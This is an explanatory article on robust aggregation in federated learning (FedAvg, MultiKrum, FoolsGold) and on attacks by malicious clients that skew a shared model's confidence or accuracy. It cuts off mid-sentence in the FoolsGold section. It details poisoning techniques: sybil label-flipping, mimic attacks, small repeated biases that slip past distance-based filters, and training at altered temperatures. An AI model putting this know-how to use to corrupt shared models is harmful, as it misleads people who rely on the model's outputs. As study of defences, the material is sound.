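# FLTrust, FoolsGold and MultiKrum: robust aggregation in federated learning and attacks on model confidence

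## How does federated learning work, and what does it mean for a model's confidence to be right?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many people or organisations who hold it. A central server keeps the shared model. The participants, or clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only their changes to the model, which the server merges into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the photos people take and the words they type make good training data, but people would rather not upload them. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *FLTrust* that Google was using federated learning for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, WeBank for credit risk and a group of pharmaceutical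 companies for drug discovery.

The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't directly check what a client did with it, and a malicious client can send back changes that damage the model. Merging rules that limit such damage, including MultiKrum, FoolsGold and FLTrust, are called robust aggregation. Their designers tested them mainly on whether the shared model still gave the right answers. But a classifier also attaches a probability to each answer, and some systems act on it, for instance by passing only the doubtful cases to a doctor. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* that malicious clients can raise or lower this probability while barely changing the share of right answers.

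### A round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current model, a long list of numbers $w$ (the parameters), to some of the clients. Each of these clients then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, finds the direction to move the parameters that would reduce the error on that batch, takes a small step that way, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. After a few steps, client $k$ has its own version $w_k$, and it uploads the difference $\Delta_k = w_k - w$, called the client update. Finally, the server applies an aggregation rule, a formula that combines all the client updates into one change to the shared model.

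The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each update by the client's amount of data:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round. If one client with 100 examples sends an update of +0.4 for some parameter and another with 300 examples sends −0.2, the parameter changes by 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.05. Some versions also multiply the sum by a server learning rate.

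Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can work well if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In federated learning, the broadcast at the start of every round provides this common starting point. Taking several local steps per round also saves bandwidth. In the same paper, it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a single gradient per round.

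The server usually picks only a random sample of clients for each round, because adding more brings diminishing returns. If it picks a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions, a phone may never be picked twice, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out. In a federation of a few hospitals or banks, most clients take part in every round.

Sampling also makes the number of attackers vary randomly from round to round. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the server draws 5 clients out of 50, of which 13 are malicious. With these numbers, about one round in five would have no malicious clients, and about one in ten would have a malicious majority.

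### Clients whose data differ

If training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client would hold a small but representative sample of the whole. Such data are called IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data differ more than this. For example, one person photographs dogs, another photographs receipts, and a third hardly takes photos. With such non-IID data, a client's update may improve the model for that client but make it worse for others. Much of the research studies label skew, a form of non-IID data in which clients hold the classes in different proportions but the examples within each class follow the same distribution at every client.

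Researchers mostly simulate label skew by splitting up a public dataset. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, did so with the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves sets of proportions that add up to one. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and made 100 clients with 500 images each. For every client they drew a class mix

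$$q \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the overall class mix and the concentration $\alpha$ sets how alike the clients are. As $\alpha$ grows, every client approaches the overall mix; as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. FedAvg suffers badly at the skewed end. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, its accuracy fell to around 35%, where ordinary training on the pooled data reached 86%. There was no attacker in any of this.

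*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes the Dirichlet split as still common practice and treats $\alpha = 0.5$ as severe skew. Values of $\alpha$ need care when compared between papers, because the notation differs. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by proportions that sum to one, whereas the 2026 paper gives the full $\alpha$ to every class, so with ten equally common classes its 0.5 corresponds to 5 in the older notation. Lee and colleagues instead draw, for each class, the shares that go to the various clients, with $\alpha = 1$ by default, so their clients differ in how much data they have as well as in which classes.

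For a defender the trouble with non-IID data is that an odd-looking update proves very little, since honest clients send odd-looking updates too. Any rule that tries to sort the clients needs some measure of how alike two updates are. One choice is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Another is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the updates $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

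Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. The updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart but have cosine similarity 1. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, prefer cosine similarity because honest updates vary in length, if only through clients' different learning rates, and because an attacker can scale an update freely but weakens the attack by changing its direction.

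### Malicious clients and what they are after

The literature calls a client Byzantine if it may send the server anything at all. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city, trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine client might be a stalled machine, or it might belong to an attacker who has read the server's code. Proofs about robust rules usually assume an attacker, which is the worse case. For example, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) allows Byzantine machines to know the aggregation rule, see everyone else's updates and work together.

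Plain averaging has no defence against even one such client. Suppose ten clients carry equal weight and the nine honest ones all send +1 for some parameter. If the tenth wants the average to come out at −5, it sends −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. The general proof by Blanchard and colleagues is the same subtraction. For any rule that adds up the updates with fixed nonzero weights $\lambda_k$, and for any result $U$ that the attacker would like, the last client sends

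$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{k<n} \lambda_k \Delta_k\Big)$$

and the sum equals $U$ exactly. Hitting $U$ on the nose requires knowing the other updates, but a cruder attacker can do without that knowledge and simply multiply a harmful update by a large number. FedAvg adds a weakness of its own, since the weights depend on how much data each client has, and a client can inflate that by copying its examples.

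An attacker can also gain influence in federated learning by controlling several client accounts, called sybils. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where one faulty party may present many identities. Fung and colleagues tested it with ten honest clients, each holding the images of a different handwritten digit, and sybils holding images of 1s labeled as 7s. With one sybil, the shared model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it read 96.2% of them as 7s, because the two sybils together outweighed the only honest client that had any 1s. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell from 90.2% to 88.8%, a drop small enough to go unnoticed.

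"Byzantine" describes what a client may send and "sybil" describes who controls it, so a client can be either or both. A client that manipulates confidence in the way Lee and colleagues describe uses very little of a Byzantine client's freedom to send arbitrary updates. It trains on its own correctly labelled data with altered settings and sends the resulting update.

Attackers also have different aims. An untargeted attack tries to make the model less accurate overall, which the server can detect fairly easily if it has any test data. A targeted or backdoor attack tries to make the model fail only on inputs the attacker chooses. In the example from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the attacker trains the model to label green cars as birds, either all green cars or only those with a small visual mark, while keeping it accurate on everything else. The sybils' attack involving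 1s and 7s is also targeted. The two categories can overlap, as when an attack spoils the model for everyone except a few favoured clients.

An attack on confidence changes the probabilities a model attaches to its answers while leaving its overall accuracy and, ideally, each individual answer unchanged. Most earlier attacks of this kind targeted trained models. The attacker altered an input slightly to change the probability but not the predicted class. This requires access to the model's internals or a great many queries, and it affects only the inputs the attacker can alter. Lee and colleagues instead carried out the attack during federated training, where it alters the shared model for every user.

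### Confidence, calibration and how to measure them

For each input, a classifier first produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the first class, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.67.

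The softmax formula does not guarantee that predictions made with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. The model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

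To measure this, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence and compares the accuracy of each bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with its average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The signed ECE is the same sum without the absolute value:

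$$\text{sECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

Under this convention a negative value means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence, which is easy to get backwards. Here are two invented models, A and B, with 100 test predictions each:

| Confidence bin | A: predictions | A: mean confidence | A: accuracy | B: predictions | B: mean confidence | B: accuracy |
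|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Model A gets 12 + 18 + 40 = 70 predictions right and model B gets 30 + 24 + 16 = 70, so both have an accuracy of 70%. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.12 for A and 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12 for B. If we keep the sign of each gap, the sum is 0.02 − 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.08 for A and 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.08 for B. The models therefore have the same accuracy and ECE, even though one is overconfident and the other underconfident.

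The difference affects anyone who relies on a model's confidence. Suppose a clinic sends every prediction with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor. With model A, the doctor reviews 50 cases and 10 errors go unreviewed. With model B, the doctor reviews 80 cases, 54 of which the model had right, and 4 errors go unreviewed.

The signed version has a shortcut. Adding up the bin accuracies by weight simply gives back the overall accuracy, and the same goes for confidence, so the bins cancel:

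$$\text{sECE} = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}$$

For A that is 0.70 − 0.78, or −0.08. Unlike the ordinary ECE, the signed ECE doesn't depend on where the bins are drawn. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a model that is overconfident on half its inputs and equally underconfident on the other half scores zero. The two numbers are therefore best read together. When the ECE equals the absolute value of the signed ECE, no bin has an error with the opposite sign to the overall error.

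Mirror-image pairs like A and B occur in practice. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues produced one shared model with an accuracy of 68.63% and a signed ECE of −6.00 percentage points, and another with 68.46% and +5.89. The only difference was the setting that the malicious clients used. These figures are averages over five runs, and the second signed error varied by about three points between runs, so luck partly explains why the two errors are nearly equal in size, but not why they have opposite signs.

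Papers in this literature also report two other measures alongside ECE. Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true class. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's list of class probabilities and a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

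A model can be badly calibrated even when nobody attacks it. Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of 2017 tended to be overconfident. Their plausible explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Federated training adds to the problem. In *FedCal*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that FedAvg models become worse calibrated as the clients' data become more skewed. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the shared model was already 15.59 points overconfident when every client trained normally. The harm an attack does to confidence therefore has to be measured as a change from the model's calibration error without the attack, which is rarely zero.

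### Softmax temperature, after training and during it

One can make all of a model's probabilities sharper or flatter by dividing the logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_c^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above, the confidence is 0.67 at $T = 1$, drops to 0.51 at $T = 2$ and rises to 0.87 at $T = 0.5$. The first class wins every time, since dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest. Very high temperatures drive the probabilities towards an even split between the classes, and very low ones put nearly everything on the winner. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the entropy of the probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty, rises steadily with the temperature in between. (They work with $\beta = 1/T$,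 so their formulas run the other way.)

Temperature is best known as a setting adjusted after training. Users of language models raise or lower it to make the generated text more or less random. Engineers also use it to correct a classifier's confidence, a method called temperature scaling. They train at $T = 1$, freeze the parameters, and then pick the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples the model has not seen. This method fits only one number and leaves accuracy unchanged. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of one CIFAR-100 network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

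Using a temperature during training is a different matter, despite the shared formula. The training loss now depends on $p^{(T)}$, and its gradient with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\big(p_c^{(T)} - y_c\big)$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent therefore takes different steps and arrives at different parameters. The guarantee that accuracy stays the same is gone, because it held only for frozen logits. There is nothing sinister about this in itself, and some researchers adjust the training temperature in federated learning to make the model converge faster or generalise better. It becomes temperature manipulation when malicious clients train at a $T$ other than 1 while everyone goes on using the shared model at $T = 1$. The direction of the effect may then surprise a reader who knows only the repair tool: a high temperature after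 training lowers a model's confidence, but clients that train at a high temperature leave the shared model overconfident.

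## How does MultiKrum decide which updates to average?

MultiKrum measures the distances between the updates, drops those that lie far from their neighbours and averages the rest. FedAvg, by contrast, includes every update in the sum, however far it lies from the others. MultiKrum extends Krum, a 2017 rule by Blanchard and colleagues that keeps only one update.

### Choosing one update by its neighbours

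A single Byzantine client can dictate the result of any rule that averages updates with fixed nonzero weights. The server could give that client a weight of zero, but only if it knew which client to distrust. A rule that withstands even one attacker therefore needs weights that depend on the updates.

One obvious rule, picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, works against one attacker but not against two, as Blanchard and colleagues show. Suppose eight honest clients send 0, one attacker sends 90 and an accomplice sends 10. The sum of squared distances is 8,200 for each honest update but only 7,200 for the accomplice's, so the rule picks the accomplice's update. This happens because the rule always picks the update closest to the average of all ten, and the update of 90 moves that average to 10.

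The server could instead examine every group of $n-f$ clients and keep the group whose updates are closest together, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients the server is designed to tolerate. This method is less affected by updates far from the rest, but with 100 clients and $f = 10$ there are about 17 trillion groups to examine.

Krum combines the two ideas. It gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours only:

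$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the shared model. In the example with the accomplice, $n = 10$ and $f = 2$, so each score covers six neighbours. Every honest client scores 0 and the accomplice scores 600.

### From Krum to MultiKrum

Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, which wastes most of the clients' work. MultiKrum computes the same scores but averages the $m$ updates with the lowest ones, so Krum is the case $m = 1$. The table shows five clients whose updates have two parameters each. The first four clients are honest and $f = 1$, so each score covers two neighbours. The last column shows the scores with three neighbours, which some papers use.

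| Client | Update | Score, two neighbours | Score, three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 16 |
| B | (2, 1) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 10 |
| C | (2, 3) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 14 |
| D | (4, 2) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 20 |
| E (attacker) | (−11, 3) | 148 + 169 = 317 | 490 |

The mean of the honest updates is (2.25, 1.75). Plain averaging over all five gives (−0.4, 2), so the attacker has reversed the sign of the first coordinate. Krum picks B's update, (2, 1). MultiKrum with $m = 4$ averages A, B, C and D, which gives the honest mean. With $m = 2$ it averages B and A and gets (1.5, 1), which excludes the attacker but also two honest clients.

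MultiKrum now usually means taking the $m$ updates with the lowest scores from a single pass. Blanchard and colleagues originally described a slower procedure, in which the server runs Krum, removes the winner and repeats, and they left open whether a single pass could replace it. The choice of $m$ varies between papers and software. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) allows any $m$ up to $n-f-2$, and Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum*, the documentation of a software library, gives $n-f-2$ as the default. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) goes up to $n-f$. The federated learning framework Flower lets the user choose $m$, as its MultiKrum source code shows. With five clients and $f = 1$, the server can average at most two updates under the $n-f-2$ limit and up to four under the $n-f$ limit.

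The neighbour count also varies. Flower follows the original $n-f-2$, whereas Bareilles and colleagues take the $n-f$ nearest points including the update itself, which leaves $n-f-1$ others. In the table, using $n-f-1$ neighbours changes the second-ranked update from A to C, so with $m = 2$ the result would be (2, 2) instead of (1.5, 1). Two experiments that report results for "MultiKrum" may therefore have used noticeably different rules, especially with few clients per round.

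A larger $m$ speeds up training, since averaging more honest updates removes more of their noise. According to the *Supplementary proofs* to *AGGREGATHOR*, training without attackers runs at roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ times the speed of plain averaging. With 100 clients, Krum ($m = 1$) would therefore train at about a tenth of that speed.

The server compares every pair of clients' updates, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of clients. It takes $O(n^2(d + \log n))$ time, where $n$ is the number of clients and $d$ is the number of model parameters. A hundred clients make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, and each comparison covers every parameter. This hardly matters for the handful of clients in a hospital federation. Damaskinos and colleagues measured a 19% overhead for their MultiKrum system compared with ordinary TensorFlow, the machine-learning software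 they built it on.

### The limit on $f$ and the meaning of Byzantine resilience

Krum's original guarantee requires $n$ to be at least $2f + 3$, so five clients allow for one attacker, ten allow for three, and a hundred allow for 48. This condition ensures that every update has at least one honest neighbour, because at most $f$ of its $n-f-2$ neighbours are Byzantine and at least $n-2f-2$ are therefore honest. To get a low score, a malicious update must be close to some honest update, however close it is to other malicious ones.

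The number of neighbours counted also limits how much attackers can change an honest client's score. Each honest update has $f+1$ others outside its neighbour list, and at least one of those is honest. Any malicious update on the list is therefore at least as close as some honest update off it. Blanchard and colleagues combine these two facts to show that if a malicious update has the lowest score, its distance from the honest updates is bounded by the distances among them.

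No aggregation rule can work once half the clients are Byzantine. If half send 0 and half send 1, the server can't tell from the updates which half is honest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tolerates any Byzantine share below half by using the larger neighbour count, for which $n > 2f$ is enough.

The server must also choose $f$ without knowing how many attackers there are. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) treats the $f$ in the formula as an estimate, separate from the true number. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too high, each score uses fewer neighbours and the server may discard honest updates unnecessarily. Random sampling of clients makes $f$ harder to choose because the number of attackers varies between rounds. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, with five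 clients per round, the condition allows $f = 1$ at most, but nearly four rounds in ten would contain two or more attackers.

As for what the guarantee says, let $g$ be the true gradient and $F$ the output of the rule. Blanchard and colleagues call a rule $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if, whatever the $f$ Byzantine clients send,

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$$

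where $\alpha$ is an angle of less than 90 degrees (and has nothing to do with the Dirichlet concentration). In words, the output on average still points broadly the same way as the true gradient, so training still makes progress. A second condition keeps the output's length under control, so that rare enormous steps can't undo this progress.

The proof makes two assumptions that may not hold in federated learning. The first is that honest clients send independent draws from a single distribution centred on the gradient $g$, which is false for non-IID data. The second is that the typical distance of these draws from $g$, multiplied by a factor $\eta(n,f)$, is smaller than the length of $g$. For $n = 5$ and $f = 1$ the factor is $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, so the typical distance must be less than about a quarter of the length of $g$. Near the end of training, the gradient shrinks while the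 noise remains, so the second assumption fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) argues that convergence is not enough, because an attacker can influence where a model with many parameters converges, and the result may be poor. Damaskinos and colleagues therefore distinguish weak Byzantine resilience, which requires only convergence, from strong Byzantine resilience, which also requires every parameter of the output to be close to that of some honest update. MultiKrum has only weak Byzantine resilience.

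### The robustness coefficient

In 2019, the *Supplementary proofs* extended Krum's guarantee to MultiKrum for $m$ up to $n-f-2$, again assuming that honest updates come from a single distribution. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues proved a worst-case guarantee that assumes nothing about how honest updates are distributed, which suits non-IID data much better. Given the 2019 result, this is better described as the first proof of MultiKrum's worst-case robustness, although they present it as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

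Their measure is the robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$. Take any $n$ updates and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them that might be the honest ones. Let $\mu_S$ be the mean of that group and $\sigma_S^2$ its variance. Then

$$\kappa^* = \sup_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n,\,S}\; \frac{\|F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_S^2}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean. The denominator is the honest variance, the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take with $f$ attackers. Plain averaging has an infinite coefficient because one client can move the output arbitrarily far.

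Nobody has computed $\kappa^*$ exactly for MultiKrum, but Bareilles and colleagues bound it from both sides. For $m = n-f$ the upper bound is

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{\left(\sqrt{2f} + \sqrt{n-2f} + f/\sqrt{n-f}\right)^2}{n-2f}$$

and, provided that $n > 3f$, the lower bound is

$$\kappa^* \ge \frac{4f}{n-2f}$$

With $n = 5$, $f = 1$ and $m = 4$, the upper bound is (1.414 + 1.732 + 0.5)² / 3, or about 4.43, and the lower bound is 4/3, or about 1.33. Taking square roots turns these bounds into distances, so the most one attacker among five can shift the result is between 1.2 and 2.1 times the standard deviation of the honest updates.

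The lower bound comes from an example in which the four honest clients send −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attacker sends a number just below +1. The attacker's number is slightly closer to the zeros than −1 is, so MultiKrum drops the honest −1 and keeps the attacker's number. The output is almost +0.25, whereas the honest mean is −0.25. The squared error is therefore almost 0.25, and dividing it by the honest variance of 0.1875 gives a ratio of about 1.33.

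| | Krum, lower | Krum, upper | MultiKrum ($m = n-f$), lower | MultiKrum ($m = n-f$), upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 5$, $f = 1$ | 1.00 | 7.77 | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| $n = 100$, $f = 10$ | 1.20 | 6.56 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

These ranges overlap, so they are consistent with the common preference for MultiKrum over Krum but don't prove that MultiKrum is more robust. With five clients, the worst known example for MultiKrum is worse than the worst known example for Krum. With five clients and $m = 2$, MultiKrum's upper bound is 7.77, no better than Krum's. This version of the rule allows setting $f = 2$ as a precaution, but doing so raises the upper bound for $m = n-f$ from 4.4 to about 17. The theorem applies to the larger neighbour count, not to the $n-f-2$ neighbours in Flower's code.

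More important than the exact constant is what it multiplies. If the honest clients all send nearly the same update, the attacker can hardly move the result at all. If the honest variance is a hundred times larger, the same $\kappa^*$ permits an error ten times as long. Non-IID data have exactly this effect, so the guarantee is weakest in the setting for which federated learning was designed. More training doesn't help either. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ and clients that send full gradients, the squared length of the remaining gradient after $T$ rounds is at most

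$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

where $G^2$ bounds the variance of the honest gradients, $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change, and $\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. The second term vanishes as $T$ grows but the first does not. Better rules can shrink the first term only so far, since no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.33 for one attacker among five. All of these bounds concern the size of the error in the parameters and are silent about whether it shows up in the model's accuracy or its confidence.

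### Deviations inside the honest spread

Distances do little to distinguish a malicious update from honest ones when it lies within their spread. If the attacker among the five clients sends (0, 3) instead of (−11, 3), the scores become 6 for A, 5 for B, 8 for C, 10 for D and 9 for the attacker. With $m = 4$, MultiKrum drops D, who is honest but holds unusual data, and averages the attacker's update with the other three. The result is (1.25, 2), about 1.03 away from the honest mean. Plain averaging would have given (1.8, 2), about half as far away, because D's update would have partly offset the attacker's.

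The ratio of squared error to honest variance in this example is 0.57, well within the proven bound, so MultiKrum is working as intended. Allouah and colleagues note that differences in the clients' data can hide an attacker's deviation.

A small deviation can add up to a large one if it is repeated in the same direction over many rounds. Honest noise partly cancels because its direction varies from round to round. Over 100 rounds, random errors of length 1 add up to about 10, whereas a constant push of 0.5 in one direction adds up to 50. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe attacks of this kind as hard to detect in any particular round, and report that they break most earlier robust methods. MultiKrum scores each round's updates without using earlier rounds, so it cannot detect a client's repeated bias. Several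 attackers who push in the same direction also lower one another's scores, because their updates are near neighbours.

The more parameters a model has, the further an update can deviate in a single parameter while staying close to the honest updates. Suppose two honest updates to a model with a million parameters differ by 0.001 in each parameter, so the distance between them is 1. An update that matches one of them except for a difference of 1 in a single parameter is also at distance 1 from it, although that difference is a thousand times as large as the one between the honest updates. In general, this leeway grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and it motivates the distinction between weak and strong resilience.

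An attacker can do harm with updates that look honest. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all the Byzantine clients copy one honest client, which makes them impossible to tell apart from a real participant. The copies give that client's data too much weight. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and non-IID handwritten digits, Krum's accuracy was 37%, while plain averaging reached 93%.

Krum can go wrong in a similar way with no attacker present. If about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, the mean is close to 0, but Krum selects a single client's update, so it has to return either +1 or −1, and neither represents the whole group.

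### Mixing the updates before filtering them

When honest updates differ too much, the server can make them more alike before filtering them. Karimireddy and colleagues do this by bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, groups them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and passes the averages to Krum or another robust rule. Averaging cuts the variance between honest buckets by a factor of $s$. In the example with +1 and −1, many buckets of two would contain one of each and average to 0, which is the right answer.

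Bucketing lets one attacker corrupt the average of a whole bucket. With 20 clients, 2 attackers and buckets of two, up to 2 of the 10 averages are bad, so the Byzantine share may rise from 10% to 20%. The theorem for bucketing with Krum therefore requires this share to stay below a quarter after bucketing. If one of five clients is an attacker, the share is already a fifth, so the largest bucket size the theorem allows is one, which means no bucketing.

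Allouah and colleagues add that bucketing reduces the variance only on average over the random shuffles. In an unlucky round, similar clients land in the same bucket and the averages are as far apart as the original updates, which attackers can exploit. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included, and then applies the robust rule. In the five-client example with the attacker at (0, 3), mixing turns D's outlying update of (4, 2) into (2.25, 1.75), which is exactly the honest mean. The attacker's own update becomes (1.25, 2), which is also closer to the honest clients.

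In tests on handwritten digits divided very unevenly among 17 clients, 4 of them attackers, the lowest accuracy across five attacks was 10% for Krum alone, 36% with bucketing and 70% with mixing. Training without attackers reached 98%, so the attacks still reduced accuracy even with mixing.

The guarantee for mixing is that a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ gets a new coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

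Mixing lowers the upper bound substantially when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 clients and $m = 99$ in MultiKrum, the bound falls from 1.33 to 0.19. With one attacker among five clients, it rises from 4.4 to 10.9. Mixing may still help in such a small group, since these are only upper bounds, but the theorem provides no evidence that it does.

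## How does FoolsGold tell colluding clients from honest ones?

FoolsGold gives a client less weight the more its updates resemble another client's. Fung and colleagues designed it this way so that the similarity between sybils' updates would reveal them. MultiKrum does nearly the opposite, because sybils with similar updates help one another get selected. With FoolsGold, the server doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are, and the sybils may even outnumber the honest clients.

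FoolsGold assumes that sybils' updates resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do, because sybils share an objective while each honest client has its own data. In the handwritten-digit test where each honest client has images of only one digit, a client with only 3s sends updates that raise the model's score for 3 and lower the others, and a client with only 8s does the same for 8, so their updates point in quite different directions. The sybils have 1s mislabelled as 7s, so their updates all raise the score for 7 on images of 1s. These updates are very similar, though not identical, because each sybil trains on random batches.

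FoolsGold flags clients whose updates closely resemble another client's, without checking whether those updates are harmful. It therefore also flags honest clients that send similar updates, and it misses a malicious client whose updates are unlike any other's.

### From update histories to weights

The server first adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far:

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

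FoolsGold compares these histories because single updates are noisy. Suppose every update from two sybils has a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 3. In any one round, the cosine similarity between their updates is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Over 100 rounds, the shared parts add up to 100 but the random parts add up to only about 30, so the similarity between the histories is about 10,000/(10,000 + 900) = 0.92. Honest clients with similar data also share a direction, so their histories become more similar in the same way.

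A client's history also helps only if the client keeps returning under the same identity. In a federation of phones, the server may never pick the same phone twice, so each history may contain only one update.

Next, the server selects parameters to compare, only from the output layer, the last layer of the network, whose parameters act directly on the class scores. It either keeps only the largest parameters or weights each one by its size in the shared model. Otherwise sybils could look different by varying parameters that matter neither to the model nor to the attack. In a test on handwritten digits, such sybils succeeded when the server compared all 7,840 parameters and failed when it compared less than the top 10%. With only the top 1%, accuracy began to fall because honest clients also looked alike on so few parameters.

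The server then computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories on these parameters, and notes each client's highest value:

$$v_i = \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$$

Because FoolsGold uses each client's highest similarity to any other client rather than the average, one close match is enough to expose a sybil, however many dissimilar clients there are.

An honest client may happen to resemble a sybil, especially if it holds the class under attack. The sybil, however, will usually resemble another sybil even more. A step called pardoning uses this difference. Whenever $v_j > v_i$, the server reduces client $i$'s similarity to client $j$:

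$$c_{ij} \leftarrow c_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

It leaves client $j$'s similarity to client $i$ as it was. Each client then gets a provisional weight of one minus its highest remaining similarity, and the server divides all these weights by the largest of them:

$$a_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}, \qquad a_i \leftarrow \frac{a_i}{\max_k a_k}$$

This rescaling gives the best client a weight of 1, on the assumption that at least one client is honest.

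The last adjustment pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with the logit function:

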